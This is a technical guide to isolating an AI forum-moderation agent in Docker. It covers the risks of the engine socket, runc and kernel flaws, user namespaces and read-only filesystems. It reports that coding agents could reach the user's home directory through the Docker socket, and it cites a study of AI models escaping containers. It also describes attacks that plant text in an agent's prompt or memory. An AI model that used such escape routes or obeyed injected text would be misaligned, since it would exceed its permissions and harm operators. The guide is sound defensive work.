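Docker adjusts its filter to the capabilities a container has, so adding a capability can weaken both layers of protection. If the operator adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, for example, the filter also allows mounting and creating new namespaces, since the capability would be of little use otherwise.

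Datadog Security Labs tried to create a namespace in an ordinary Docker container and got "Operation not permitted". The same attempt succeeded with the seccomp filter off. The launcher's test program should make this attempt too, because the value 2 on the `Seccomp` line does not show which filter is active. A success always means something is wrong, but a refusal does not prove the filter is working if the host forbids user namespaces altogether.

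### CVE-2022-0492

In early 2022, kernel developers fixed CVE-2022-0492, a flaw in the older version of control groups. One setting names the program that the kernel runs with full root privileges on the host when a group becomes empty. The kernel did not check that a process changing this setting had CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host, so an attacker in a badly configured container could take over the host. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

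The exposed containers ran as root, with no seccomp filter and no policy from the Linux security modules AppArmor or SELinux, on hosts that let ordinary users create user namespaces. Dropping all capabilities was not enough to protect such a container, because an attacker could get the necessary ones by creating a new user namespace. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, applied no seccomp filter at the time unless the operator asked for one, so many of its containers relied on AppArmor or SELinux alone. A container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN and no such policy was in danger even without the flaw, because it already had the capability that the missing check should have required.

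Docker's defaults were enough to protect a container. The filter blocked the creation of the new namespace, and on hosts with AppArmor or SELinux, the standard container policy also blocked the attack. Because root owns the file that holds the setting, running as an ordinary user also helped, unless the attacker could first become root through a setuid program.

The forum observer's command would have blocked this attack even if the operator had replaced the default filter with a poor one, because user 20001 can't write to the file and `no-new-privileges` prevents the observer from becoming root. The people most at risk were those who had turned off a default setting to make something work and left it off.

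### Why the engine's socket gives control of the host

All these restrictions apply only to system calls that the observer's process makes, not to what another program does at the observer's request.

Docker's engine, `dockerd`, is a background program that runs as root unless the operator has chosen rootless mode. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), about a tool for sandboxing AI agents, explains that the `docker` command is only a client. It sends a request through a Unix socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, and `dockerd` carries it out. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the engine, because it will start a container with the host's whole file system attached and writable.

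An attacker who can reach the socket through the observer can request a new container with the host's files attached and whatever privileges the request specifies. Dropping the observer's capabilities doesn't prevent this, because the kernel checks the capabilities of the process that makes a system call, and `dockerd`, which has all of them, attaches the files. The observer only has to connect to the socket, send text and read the reply. Those steps need no capability, and a seccomp filter has to allow them because ordinary programs use the same calls. `no-new-privileges` makes no difference either, since the observer's own process gains no privileges.

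`--network none` does not block the container engine's socket, because a Unix socket that appears as a file works across network namespaces. The observer relies on this to connect to its model proxy.

Mounting the engine's socket read-only does not help because, as with the proxy's socket, the setting protects only the file, and the container can still send requests. A training exercise from iximiuz Labs puts a relay between the Docker client and the engine to display the traffic, which consists of ordinary web requests and responses. A request to create a container is sent the same way as a request to list images. A proxy that passes only requests for information would be safer, but it could still expose passwords, because the engine's description of a container includes its environment variables, where many programs keep them.

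The launcher runs `docker run` for each post, so it needs access to the engine, which effectively gives it root's power. That is a good reason to keep the launcher small and have it accept a report only if it exactly matches one of the 96 allowed. The model proxy does more complicated work on data that an attacker may have written. It should run under a separate account that cannot open the engine's socket, so that a flaw in the proxy doesn't give an attacker control of the host.

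### Three coding tools and one socket

Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are AI coding tools. On a Mac, each can run its agent in a sandbox that blocks everything its profile does not allow. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported that all three had the same gap. When network access was on, the agent could run the Docker client and connect to Docker Desktop, the version of Docker that developers install on their own computers. It could then use a privileged container to read and write the user's entire home directory.

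On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine, so the agent did not become root on the Mac itself. It could still read the user's keys and passwords, and change files that the user's programs would later run. Lisichkin, of the security firm Pillar Security, gave the agents direct instructions in the demonstrations and argued that text hidden in a project's files would also work. That seems likely for some attempts, given how often prompt injections still succeed, but it would also depend on the model.

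The three companies responded differently to nearly identical reports:

- Cursor rated the flaw high in severity, fixed it and published an advisory, GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc. A matching entry in NVD, the US government's database of vulnerabilities, gives a score of 7.7 and version 3.0.0 as the fix. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), the entry appeared on August 11, three weeks after Lisichkin's article.
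- OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. It said that Codex denies access to Unix sockets unless the active profile allows it, so this was not an escape from the default sandbox.
- Google's Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because the documentation already described the risk.

OpenAI has a point about defaults, since the agent needed network access, which a cautious user would leave off. But a user who turns on the network probably wants the agent to download a package, and would not expect this to give it the home directory. A warning in the documentation does little for that user. AkitaOnRails chose a different default for AI-Jail in July 2026. The sandbox now withholds Docker unless the user asks for it, and shows a warning when they do.

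Pillar Security published this finding with several others about coding agents. The overview, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), calls a privileged local daemon "a second execution environment". The sandbox's rules do not apply to a request once the daemon is handling it. An operator therefore has to ask what the observer can do itself, which programs it can reach, and what each of them will do on request.

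### Asking for a container without reaching the engine

Some agents need to build and run containers. Docker acknowledges that giving such an agent privileged mode or the host's socket compromises its isolation, and recommends a small virtual machine with its own engine. A less demanding option is to put a service between the agent and the engine.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses such a service to test how well models can build AI agents for businesses. The tested model writes a program and a Dockerfile, the recipe for a container image, then asks the service, which runs on the host, to build and run the image. The model's container has no Docker socket, and the service accepts only four kinds of request: a health check, submitting the program, deploying it and asking about the deployment. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the socket would have given the model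 the equivalent of root on the host, including control of every other container in the test.

The service is safer than the socket because the model can't set the container's options. The model can put any code in the image, but the service controls what the container can access and mounts no host directories in it. Docker warns of a similar risk with web servers that start containers for users. If the server passes a user's parameters to the engine without careful checks, a malicious user can make the engine create any container.

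AppSci-Bench gives the finished program its model credentials in environment variables, where code that the tested model wrote can read them. That may be acceptable in a benchmark with credentials of limited value. The forum observer's proxy avoids this exposure by keeping the key on the host. The observer also does not need a build service, because the launcher always starts the same image.

### Privileged host access to withhold

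Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that AI models could exploit known misconfigurations to escape containers, and that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task in their public set at least once. An operator should therefore expect an attacker's code, or a hijacked model with tools, to find any item in this table that the container can reach.

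| Withhold | What an attacker could do with it | How to withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engine sockets, including those of Podman, containerd and CRI-O | Start a container with any privileges and any host files the engine can access | Mount neither the socket nor the directory that contains it, such as `/run`, and keep the engine off the network |
| The host's process namespace | See the host's other programs and their command lines, and interfere with any that run as the same user | Never use `--pid host` |
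| The host's network namespace | Contact services that accept connections only from the host itself | Never use `--network host` |
| Devices | Read or overwrite a disk directly, or attack a driver in the kernel | Use neither `--device` nor `--privileged` |
| Host paths | Read keys and settings, or change files that host programs run | Mount only the proxy's socket |
| Cloud metadata, a service at a fixed address (often 169.254.169.254) that gives a cloud machine its credentials | Act in the operator's cloud account with the machine's permissions | Use `--network none`, and make the proxy refuse every destination except the model provider |
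| Orchestrator credentials, such as the token that Kubernetes puts in containers by default | Ask the orchestrator to reveal secrets or start other containers, if the token's permissions allow it | Set `automountServiceAccountToken` to false |

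## Rootless containers and the runc flaws of November 2025

The observer's command runs the program as user 20001, but Docker's engine and runc, which builds each container, still run as root. A flaw in runc can therefore give an attacker control of the whole host, and runc's maintainers disclosed three serious flaws in November 2025. A rootless container limits the damage such flaws can do. An ordinary user creates and runs it, so runc never has root privileges on the host.

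### Four arrangements that people confuse

The simplest arrangement, which the observer already uses, is to run the program as an ordinary user inside the container. But in this arrangement, a process that became root in the container would also be root to the host's kernel.

Docker can instead use a user namespace to map root in the container to an unprivileged user on the host. The engine still runs as root, according to Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*.

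In rootless mode, the engine runs without root too (Docker, *Rootless mode*). An attacker who took over the launcher could still use the engine's socket to start any container, but only with the privileges of the account that runs the engine.

Kubernetes offers user namespaces for pods, which are groups of containers that run together. The feature became generally available in version 1.36, in April 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). Each pod still has to opt in by setting `hostUsers` to false, so an upgrade alone doesn't protect existing pods. Kubernetes gives each of these pods its own range of user and group IDs on the host, which limits what a process that escapes from one pod can do to another. In practice the feature needs Linux 6.3 or later and a runtime that supports it, such as runc 1.2 or later, according to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*. The software that starts the pods usually still runs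 as root, so this is closer to Docker's remapping than to rootless mode.

The following table compares the four, assuming that user 1000 runs the rootless engine and that the reserved range for Docker starts at 100000.

| Arrangement | Host user for container root | Host user for container user 20001 | Who runs runc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `--user 20001` alone | 0 | 20001 | root |
| Remapped numbers, root engine | 100000 | 120001 | root |
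| Rootless engine | 1000 | 120000 | user 1000 |
| Kubernetes with `hostUsers: false` | Start of the pod's range, such as 65536 | 85537 for that range | normally root |

### Who owns a file

In rootless mode, the file `/etc/subuid` reserves a range of numbers for the user who runs the engine. Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces* gives an example with 65,536 numbers starting at 100000. Container root becomes the user who runs the engine, and the other container users fill the range in order:

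```
host user = 1000                          for container user 0
host user = 100000 + (container user - 1) for container users 1 to 65536
```

| Container user | Host user | What a process with that number may do on the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (root) | 1000 | Whatever user 1000 may do |
| 1 | 100000 | Use only what is open to every user |
| 33 (often a web server) | 100000 + 32 = 100032 | The same |
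| 20001 (the observer) | 100000 + 20000 = 120000 | The same |
| 65536 | 165535 | The same |

If container root creates a file in a directory mounted from the host, the file belongs to user 1000, who can open and delete it as usual. If container user 33 creates the file, it belongs to user ID 100032, which has no account on the host. User 1000 may then be unable to change the file without entering the container's user namespace.

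The same numbers determine what an attacker can do after escaping. A process that was root in the container can read and change user 1000's files, including any keys and saved passwords, but it can't install system software or read another person's private files. Red Hat considers this limit a large part of the appeal of rootless containers. It helps less if user 1000 is the operator, whose most valuable files are probably in that account.

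The launcher and the engine should therefore share a dedicated account that holds nothing else. The observer should also keep `--user 20001`, so that an escaped process runs as user 120000, who owns nothing. This only works if no real account has a user ID in the reserved range. *How does rootless Podman work?* gives the example of a person with user ID 100001, whose files a container could then open.

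Remapping under a root engine shifts the host user numbers by one from those in rootless mode. Container user 33 becomes host user 100033, according to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, so an operator who changes modes must also change the permissions on mounted files. The observer has one such file, the socket of its model proxy. Connecting to a socket requires write permission, which the proxy must give to host user 120000 under remapping.

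The launcher can check the mapping by reading `/proc/self/uid_map` inside its test container. Each line gives the first user ID in the container, the first user ID on the host and the number of IDs in the range. Rootless mode should produce `0 1000 1` and `1 100000 65536`, while a container without a user namespace usually shows `0 0 4294967295`, which maps every ID to itself.

### Why building a container is a sensitive moment

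While runc builds a container, it may have root privileges on the host, yet it has to work with files from the image. If an attacker prepared the image, runc follows paths through a directory tree that the attacker designed. Another process may also swap a file after runc checks it but before runc uses it (a race condition).

Much of the danger comes from `/proc`, a directory of special files that the kernel uses to provide information and accept settings. Programs in a container need parts of it, but some settings affect the whole host. One names a program that the kernel runs when a process crashes, with full root privileges and outside any container. The control-group setting behind CVE-2022-0492 was dangerous for the same reason. Before the container's program starts, runc covers some of these files and makes others read-only. The three flaws let an attacker bypass those protections.

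### What runc failed to check

Aleksa Sarai, who works on runc, published *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* on November 5, 2025. It describes how each flaw could lead to a full escape from the container.

CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc covers sensitive files. To cover them, runc mounts the container's `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty, on top of each one, but it did not properly check that this was the real device. An attacker who had replaced `/dev/null` with a link could get runc to mount a different file from `/proc` and leave it writable. If the attacker deleted `/dev/null`, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files uncovered.

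CVE-2025-52565 is a similar flaw in how runc sets up a container's terminal. runc mounted the terminal device without enough checks and before it had covered any files or made them read-only. An attacker who replaced the device with a link could again get a writable copy of a dangerous setting.

CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect what runc writes to files in `/proc`. For example, runc applies an AppArmor or SELinux policy by writing the policy's name to one of these files. After a flaw in 2019, its developers made runc check that the file belonged to `/proc`, but not that it was the correct file. An attacker could redirect the text to a file where it had no effect, and the container would start without its policy. Redirecting it to a dangerous file could crash the host or give the attacker control of it. The maintainers had publicly discussed this possibility as future work and were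 still preparing a broader fix when researchers reported the flaw.

All three attacks required some control over how containers started. The attacker needed a custom mount configuration, which could come with a malicious image or a Dockerfile, and generally a second container that shared files with the one runc was building. Sarai wrote that the attacks could not affect people who ran only images from known, verified sources.

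The maintainers fixed the flaws in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, but did not patch versions 1.1 and older because they no longer supported them. A lesser flaw followed in June 2026. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) explains that a malicious image could make runc delete certain files on the host or create a few fixed links there. Docker users were not exposed, but Podman and containerd users could be. This flaw is fixed in 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3, so these are the oldest versions worth running.

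### What file ownership could and couldn't stop

The advisories for the November flaws list different mitigations for each.

| Mitigation | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User namespace that excludes host root | Blocks the most serious attacks | Blocks the most serious attacks | Not listed |
| Ordinary user in the container, with `no-new-privileges` | Blocks writes to the dangerous files | Blocks writes to the dangerous files | Not listed |
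| Rootless operation | Adds protection | Adds protection | Blocks the escalation entirely |
| Default AppArmor profile | Helps on its own | No help | Little or no help |
| Default SELinux policy | Little or no help | Helps on its own | Little or no help |

AppArmor and SELinux also protect much less against the first two flaws if the attacker can use CVE-2025-52881 to start a container without its policy.

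User namespaces protect against the first two flaws through ordinary file ownership. Host root owns the dangerous files in `/proc`, and only the owner may write to them. In a user namespace, container root has a different user ID on the host, so the kernel refuses the write even if runc has mistakenly exposed the file. Container root's capabilities can't override this, because they don't apply to files whose owner is outside the namespace.

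OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025) notes that an attacker in a user namespace could still get runc to mount a host file from inside a private directory. Because runc opens the path as root, the attacker bypasses the directory's permissions and is limited only by the file's own.

In CVE-2025-52881, runc itself writes to the dangerous file. If runc runs as host root, the kernel allows the write whatever user IDs the container uses. In rootless mode, runc runs as user 1000 and the kernel refuses the write. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) therefore recommends rootless operation for this flaw and does not list user namespaces alone as a mitigation.

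The maintainers recommend user namespaces to everyone, calling them "one of the best security hardening mechanisms against container breakouts" in the advisory text that appears in GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025). Kubernetes (2025) demonstrated user namespaces mitigating two older flaws, CVE-2022-0492 and CVE-2024-21626, the second of which was also in runc. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from such containers as security flaws.

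### An observer with a fixed image and fixed mounts

A hostile forum post could not have exploited the three flaws against the observer described here. The operator chooses the image and the mounts, and nothing reads the post until runc has finished building the container. The only file observers share is the proxy's socket, which they can't replace. The container also runs without a terminal, so runc shouldn't need to set up the device involved in CVE-2025-52565. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, considers the risk much lower where operators control their images.

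The image is the remaining way in, since the operator probably didn't write everything in it. A malicious library or base image could carry an attack that runs when the next container starts. Building the image can be dangerous too, because a Dockerfile can specify custom mounts. The operator should build it on a separate machine with an up-to-date runc. It is also better to avoid using `docker exec` on a running observer, since that makes runc start another process in a container that an attacker may already control.

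Rootless mode is still worth using, because the next runc flaw may not require a malicious image. But it loses AppArmor's protection, which Docker doesn't support for rootless containers, and resource limits need the extra configuration that Docker describes. The tradeoff seems good for the observer, because AppArmor's default profile would have helped with only one of the three flaws, and another could disable it.

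### The case against user namespaces

To create a rootless container, an ordinary user must be able to create a user namespace. The capabilities held inside that namespace let the user reach kernel code otherwise reserved for root, such as the code that configures firewalls. If that code has a flaw, any program on the machine may be able to exploit it and become root on the host.

Google offered researchers up to $133,000 for a working attack on the Linux kernel (Google, 2023). In *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction* (2023), AppArmor developer John Johansen cites Google's finding that 44% of the attacks required user namespaces that ordinary users could create. Researchers seeking rewards may not choose the same flaws as criminals, so the percentage is only a rough guide to real attacks.

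Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock*, lists two flaws from 2026, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, among the kernel flaws that attackers could exploit only through user namespaces, and notes that advisories recommended disabling user namespaces for ordinary users as a temporary measure. The "only" is too strong for Dirty Frag, since according to the security firm Mondoo, one of its two parts needs no user namespace, and combining the parts gave an attacker root on every major distribution.

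iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* applies the objection to containers in general. User namespaces help when an operator misconfigures a container or the runtime has a flaw, but an attack on the kernel usually gives the attacker root regardless of the container's user number. iximiuz Labs repeats an estimate from the company Edera that user namespaces increase the kernel surface exposed to a container by more than 200%. Edera sells isolation based on virtual machines, so it benefits from the comparison, but its basic point about the shared kernel is correct.

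On Debian and Ubuntu, an administrator can stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces without affecting root's containers. Solar Designer (2024) points out in *Linux* that the usual switch on other distributions also stops containers that root starts. Solar Designer also passes on a suggestion to disable only network namespaces, since exploiting many of the flaws requires one. That wouldn't suit the observer, because `--network none` gives the container its own network namespace.

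Ubuntu found the complete ban too disruptive for everyday use because it breaks desktop environments and container software. Since version 23.10, Ubuntu has used AppArmor to let selected programs create user namespaces with capabilities and to restrict the rest. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, rootless Docker needs an AppArmor profile to run there, and Ubuntu's packages include that profile but Docker's installation script does not.

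The security firm Qualys found three ways around Ubuntu's restriction. One was to start a permitted program that could then run any other program. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* accepts that the protection is imperfect but argues that it is better than none. In March 2026 Qualys (2026) reported flaws in AppArmor itself that also let an ordinary user lift the restriction.

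Defenders of rootless operation don't deny that user namespaces expose more of the kernel. In a discussion of his patches, *[RFC PATCH v1 00/11] Landlock*, Salaün agreed that blocking user namespaces would be enough to limit the exposure, but objected that it would break every feature that depends on them. His alternative would let a program give up particular capabilities and kinds of namespace while keeping the ones it needs.

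runc's maintainers make a different point. Running a container in a user namespace does not mean letting the program inside create more of them, and most container engines use a seccomp filter to prevent that. This reply works well for the observer, which also has no capabilities in the namespace it starts in. Code that takes over the observer can't use the additional kernel features, so Edera's percentage says little about this particular container.

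The remaining risk comes from other programs on the host, because the launcher's account must be able to create user namespaces. On a machine that only runs observers, this risk is small and rootless mode is the better choice. On a machine with many users, the operator could instead run Docker's engine as root with remapped user IDs and forbid ordinary users to create user namespaces. A flaw like CVE-2025-52881 would then be more dangerous, but ordinary users could attack less of the kernel.

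### Sandlock, a sandbox without a container

A program can also give up access to files and the network without entering a container. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that does this for code run by AI agents. The tool needs no root privileges, container image, control groups or namespaces, so it should still work where user namespaces are banned.

Sandlock enforces as much as it can through two kernel features, Landlock and a seccomp filter. Landlock is a Linux security module that lets an ordinary process restrict itself and its children. Sandlock uses it for rules known in advance, such as which directories the program may read and which network ports it may use. The seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover.

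A seccomp filter can't read the memory that holds a connection's destination address, so Sandlock has the kernel pause the system call and notify a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against a list and makes the connection itself, so the program can't pass the check with one address and then substitute another. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name only once, at the start, so a later change to the name's address can't redirect the program.

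An operator can connect several sandboxed programs in a pipeline and restrict each differently. For the forum observer, one program could parse posts without network access, and another could contact the model without access to private files. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that this does not make the data in the pipeline trustworthy. A hijacked parser could still send malicious text to the next program.

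They measured Sandlock on a six-core workstation with 8 GB of memory:

- It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a small program, for a total of about 6. Docker took about 44 times as long.
- The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. In Docker it reached about 76% of its normal speed.
- When the supervisor had to check each message, a network round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Docker added no measurable delay there.

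Sandlock's faster start matters to a coding agent that runs dozens of commands a minute, but much less to the observer. At 33,500 posts a day, Docker's startup time would add up to roughly two and a half hours, compared with a little over three minutes for Sandlock. But each observer already spends about ten seconds on a post, so Docker would add less than 3% to the time per post.

There is less evidence for Sandlock's security than for its speed. Wang and Zheng ran ten tests of what the sandbox should allow or refuse, and all ten passed, but they did not report having anyone try to break out. Sandlock's memory limit relies on the supervisor counting what the program requests, and they consider control groups stronger against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine's resources. The sandboxed program also keeps the user ID of whoever started it, so an attacker who got past Landlock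 could open that person's files.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and fails to start on an older kernel rather than running with weaker rules. It suits developers who can't set up containers or who start many short commands. A rootless container has firmer resource limits and a separate user ID, which suit an observer that reads hostile posts all day. Neither Sandlock nor a rootless container protects the host from a flaw in the shared kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, when hostile users share a machine.

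## Read-only filesystems and the Copy Fail flaw

The forum observer must not be able to change its own code, and `--read-only` enforces this by making the kernel block ordinary attempts to change the container's files. In April 2026, researchers published a kernel flaw called Copy Fail that bypasses this protection. It lets an attacker change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file without making a write request. An attacker who used it inside one observer could have altered the code that the next observer ran.

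### Layers, and where a write goes

A container image is a stack of layers. Each build step that changes files adds a layer containing only the differences from the layers below, according to Docker's *Storage drivers*. When Docker starts a container, it puts an empty writable layer on top, and a kernel feature called OverlayFS presents the whole stack as one directory tree.

If a program in the container changes a file from the image, OverlayFS copies the entire file into the writable layer and changes the copy. If the program deletes the file, OverlayFS adds a marker that hides it. The image doesn't change, so Docker can store it once and start any number of containers from it. Deleting a container deletes its writable layer.

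The same design can expose secrets. If one build step copies a password into the image and the next step deletes it, the password is still in the earlier layer, and anyone who has the image can extract it.

`--read-only` makes the combined tree read-only. The kernel then blocks even root from creating, changing, renaming or deleting anything in it, and returns the error "Read-only file system". But a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN could remount the tree as writable, so the option is only reliable in a container without that capability.

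Container Security Training's *2.5. Volume security* demonstrates the refusal with a command that writes to `/tmp`. The command fails in a read-only container and works once the user adds `--tmpfs /tmp`, which mounts an in-memory directory there. Docker's *tmpfs mounts* warns that the kernel may swap the contents of such a directory to disk, which the observer's `--memory-swap` setting prevents. An in-memory directory also hides whatever the image had at the same path, so mounting one over the prompt's directory would leave the observer without instructions.

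Many programs write files that their developers never mention. To find them, the operator can run the observer once on harmless posts without `--read-only`, then use `docker diff` to list every file that changed.

A container with a read-only mount of a host directory may still be able to write to other filesystems mounted inside that directory. Kubernetes (2024) gives the example of a network drive mounted inside `/mnt` on the host. Kubernetes 1.30 added a setting, `recursiveReadOnly`, that makes these nested mounts read-only too. Docker does this by default on Linux 5.12 or later but leaves nested mounts writable on older kernels. If `bind-recursive=readonly` is set, Docker reports an error on those kernels instead.

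A read-only mount can also fail because of a flaw in the engine. In November 2026, Docker version 29.10.1 fixed a flaw in `docker cp`, the command for copying files into a container. During a copy, a process in the container could make a read-only mount writable, and the copy could then change the host's directory. Neither problem affects the forum observer, which mounts only the proxy's socket and receives posts through standard input. They would matter to an operator who mounted a directory of model files.

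### Instructions and memory steer the observer too

The CIS Docker benchmark, a widely used security checklist, says every container's root filesystem should be read-only. Datadog's *The container's root filesystem should be set to read-only* explains that this keeps an attacker from changing programs and configuration. An AI observer's configuration includes its prompt, which is written in ordinary prose. An attacker who added "posts from this account are always safe" to the prompt could do as much harm as one who changed the program, and would need no programming skill.

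| Keep read-only | What an attacker could do by changing it | Where to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program and settings | Run any code in every later observer | The image |
| Libraries and interpreter | The same, with a change that is harder to spot | The image |
| Model files, if the model runs locally | Substitute a model that overlooks certain posts, or, with some file formats, run code when the model loads | The image or a read-only mount |
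| Instructions | Tell the model how to label the attacker's posts | The image |
| Tool definitions | Change the descriptions from which the model decides when and how to use a tool | The image |
| Memory files | Carry text from one post into the reading of later ones | Outside the container, if the observer needs any |

Memory files are the difficult case because they are only useful if something writes to them. OpenClaw's checklist file, which its agent could edit and kept rereading, is an example of what can go wrong. The forum observer avoids the problem by keeping no memory.

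An operator who wants some memory can have the launcher keep it. For example, the launcher could count the topics and labels in the last thousand reports and give each new observer the totals. An attacker could distort the totals by posting a lot but couldn't insert a sentence into them. If the observer needs free-text notes, a person should read them before they go into the next image.

### What a read-only filesystem leaves open

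The in-memory directory is still writable, and `noexec` doesn't stop Python from running a script stored there. Removing unneeded interpreters from the image helps, but an observer written in Python still needs Python. It should at least run from a directory other than `/tmp`, because Python may look for modules in its working directory.

An attacker's changes to a process's memory last until the process ends. The forum observer's process runs for at most 60 seconds, but a local model may stay loaded for weeks, so the operator should restart it on a schedule.

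The most persistent problem is a malicious library included when the operator built the image. `--read-only` preserves the library, and every new container from that image loads it. The same is true of a legitimate library with a flaw that somebody discovers a month later.

### Digests, rebuilds and verified files

The observer's command starts an image named `observer:current`, where `current` is a tag, a label that someone can move to a different image. A digest is safer because it is a SHA-256 hash of a description of the image that includes the hash of every layer, so changing one byte anywhere produces a different digest. The launcher should start `observer@sha256:` followed by the digest of the image that the operator tested.

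A digest identifies an image but does not show that its contents are safe. It is also reliable only if the software checks the hashes correctly. In September 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in its build software that let a malicious image fill the build cache with layers whose contents did not match their recorded hashes.

Pinning an image to a digest also preserves its flaws, because a read-only container can't update itself. The operator has to rebuild the image to patch it, perhaps weekly and whenever a parsing library gets a security fix, then rerun the tests and give the launcher the new digest.

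Linux can also check files each time it reads them from the disk. Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a feature of the ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems that makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes, for it. With the usual settings, the kernel hashes each 4,096-byte block of the file into 32 bytes. One block holds 128 of these hashes, and the kernel hashes those blocks in turn until only one remains. For a 100 MiB library:

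```
file blocks:   100 MiB / 4 KiB              = 25,600
hash blocks:   25,600 / 128                 = 200
               200 / 128, rounded up        = 2
               2 / 128, rounded up          = 1
total:         203 blocks of 4 KiB          = 812 KiB, about 0.8% of the file
```

The kernel can check one block of the library using only the hashes on the path to the top of the hash tree, without reading the whole file. dm-verity does the same for an entire disk or partition, which suits a host whose system files change only during updates.

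Both features protect against someone who alters the disk, such as an attacker who has already escaped to the host. The observer can't write to the disk, so an operator gains more from digests and regular rebuilds. Someone also has to compare the top hash with a trusted value, since an attacker with root could otherwise replace a file and build a new hash tree for it. Both features check data as it is read from disk into memory, but they don't check it again each time a program uses the copy in memory, which is the copy that Copy Fail changes.

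### How Copy Fail changes a file that nobody can write to

Reading from a disk is slow, so Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. All processes that read the same file share one cached copy. OverlayFS passes each read to the underlying file in the image layer, so containers that use the same layer also share the cached copy. Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* describes this sharing and how it saves memory.

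```
DISK                 PAGE CACHE                 READERS

library file  --->   one copy in memory   --->  observer 1
(unchanged)          (changed here)       --->  observer 2

--->  a container from another image

that contains the same layer

--->  a host program, if it opens

the same file
```

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let any user write four chosen bytes at a time into the cached copy of any file the user could read. An ordinary write starts with a request to open the file for writing, which the kernel refuses in a read-only container. In a writable container, OverlayFS makes a private copy of the file first. Copy Fail never asks to open the file for writing, so neither safeguard applies.

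*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the flaw to three changes in the kernel's encryption code, each of which it describes as reasonable in isolation. In 2011, developers added an algorithm that used its output area as scratch space. In 2015, they let ordinary programs use more of the kernel's encryption routines, which could then be passed cached file pages without copying them. Neither change was dangerous until 2017, when an optimization placed those pages in the area where the algorithm could write.

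Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected that this mixture of encryption and cached files might hide flaws. Theori gave the hint to its AI scanning tool, which found Copy Fail in about an hour. Theori reported the flaw on March 23, 2026, kernel developers fixed it on April 1, and Theori published it with a working exploit on April 29. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw by May 4.

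According to copy.fail, Theori's website about the flaw, the major Linux distributions had fixed kernels by then. Docker (2026) reports that most distributions were still vulnerable that day and had no fix ready. Docker's account fits better with its own actions, since it rushed out a workaround two days later.

Dirty Pipe, a 2022 flaw in how the kernel handled pipes between processes, also let users alter cached files. It affected only kernels from version 5.8 onward, while Copy Fail affected those released since 2017.

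### Why a disk check can find nothing

When a program changes a cached file normally, the kernel marks the changed page as "dirty" and later writes it to the disk. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* explains that Copy Fail leaves the page unmarked, so the kernel never writes the change back. The altered code runs while the disk still holds the original. After the kernel drops the page to free memory, or the machine restarts, the next read loads the original contents from the disk.

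File-checking tools such as AIDE and Tripwire normally read files through the page cache, like any other program, so according to copy.fail they will probably detect a change while it is still there. A scanner that examines a disk image or a snapshot will miss it, as will a tool that runs after the changed page has left the cache. CERT/CC concludes that the change bypasses checksums, and a summary quoted in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2026) says that AIDE and Tripwire "see nothing", which is too sweeping.

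A matching hash therefore proves little, but if a file's hash is wrong on the running machine and right in a snapshot of its disk, someone may have altered the cached copy. copy.fail adds that the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture can stop an altered program from starting if the administrator has set it to enforce its checks and to measure the file on every read. Few operators are likely to accept that overhead for every file.

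### From one observer to the next

An attacker needs to run code inside the container to use Copy Fail. Against the forum observer, a flaw in the parser would be enough for that, but a prompt injection would not.

The attacker could then alter the cached copy of a library in the observer's image. Deleting the container wouldn't undo the change, because the page cache belongs to the host and outlasts the container. Later observers would load the altered library. On a busy forum, some observer is nearly always using the library, so the kernel would be unlikely to drop it from memory. An attacker could therefore use one hostile post to control the observer until the machine restarted, which the first requirement is supposed to prevent.

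The damage can also spread to containers that run other images. In a follow-up article on containers, Im describes a compromised container that ran the standard Python 3.12 image. A payment service on the same machine ran an image built on that one, so the two containers shared a layer. Altering a Python file in that layer changed the code the payment service ran.

The main concern here is the model proxy, which holds the operator's key. If the operator runs it in a container built on the same base image as the observer, an attacker could reach it by this route. The proxy should either run directly on the host or use a base image that shares no layers with the observer's.

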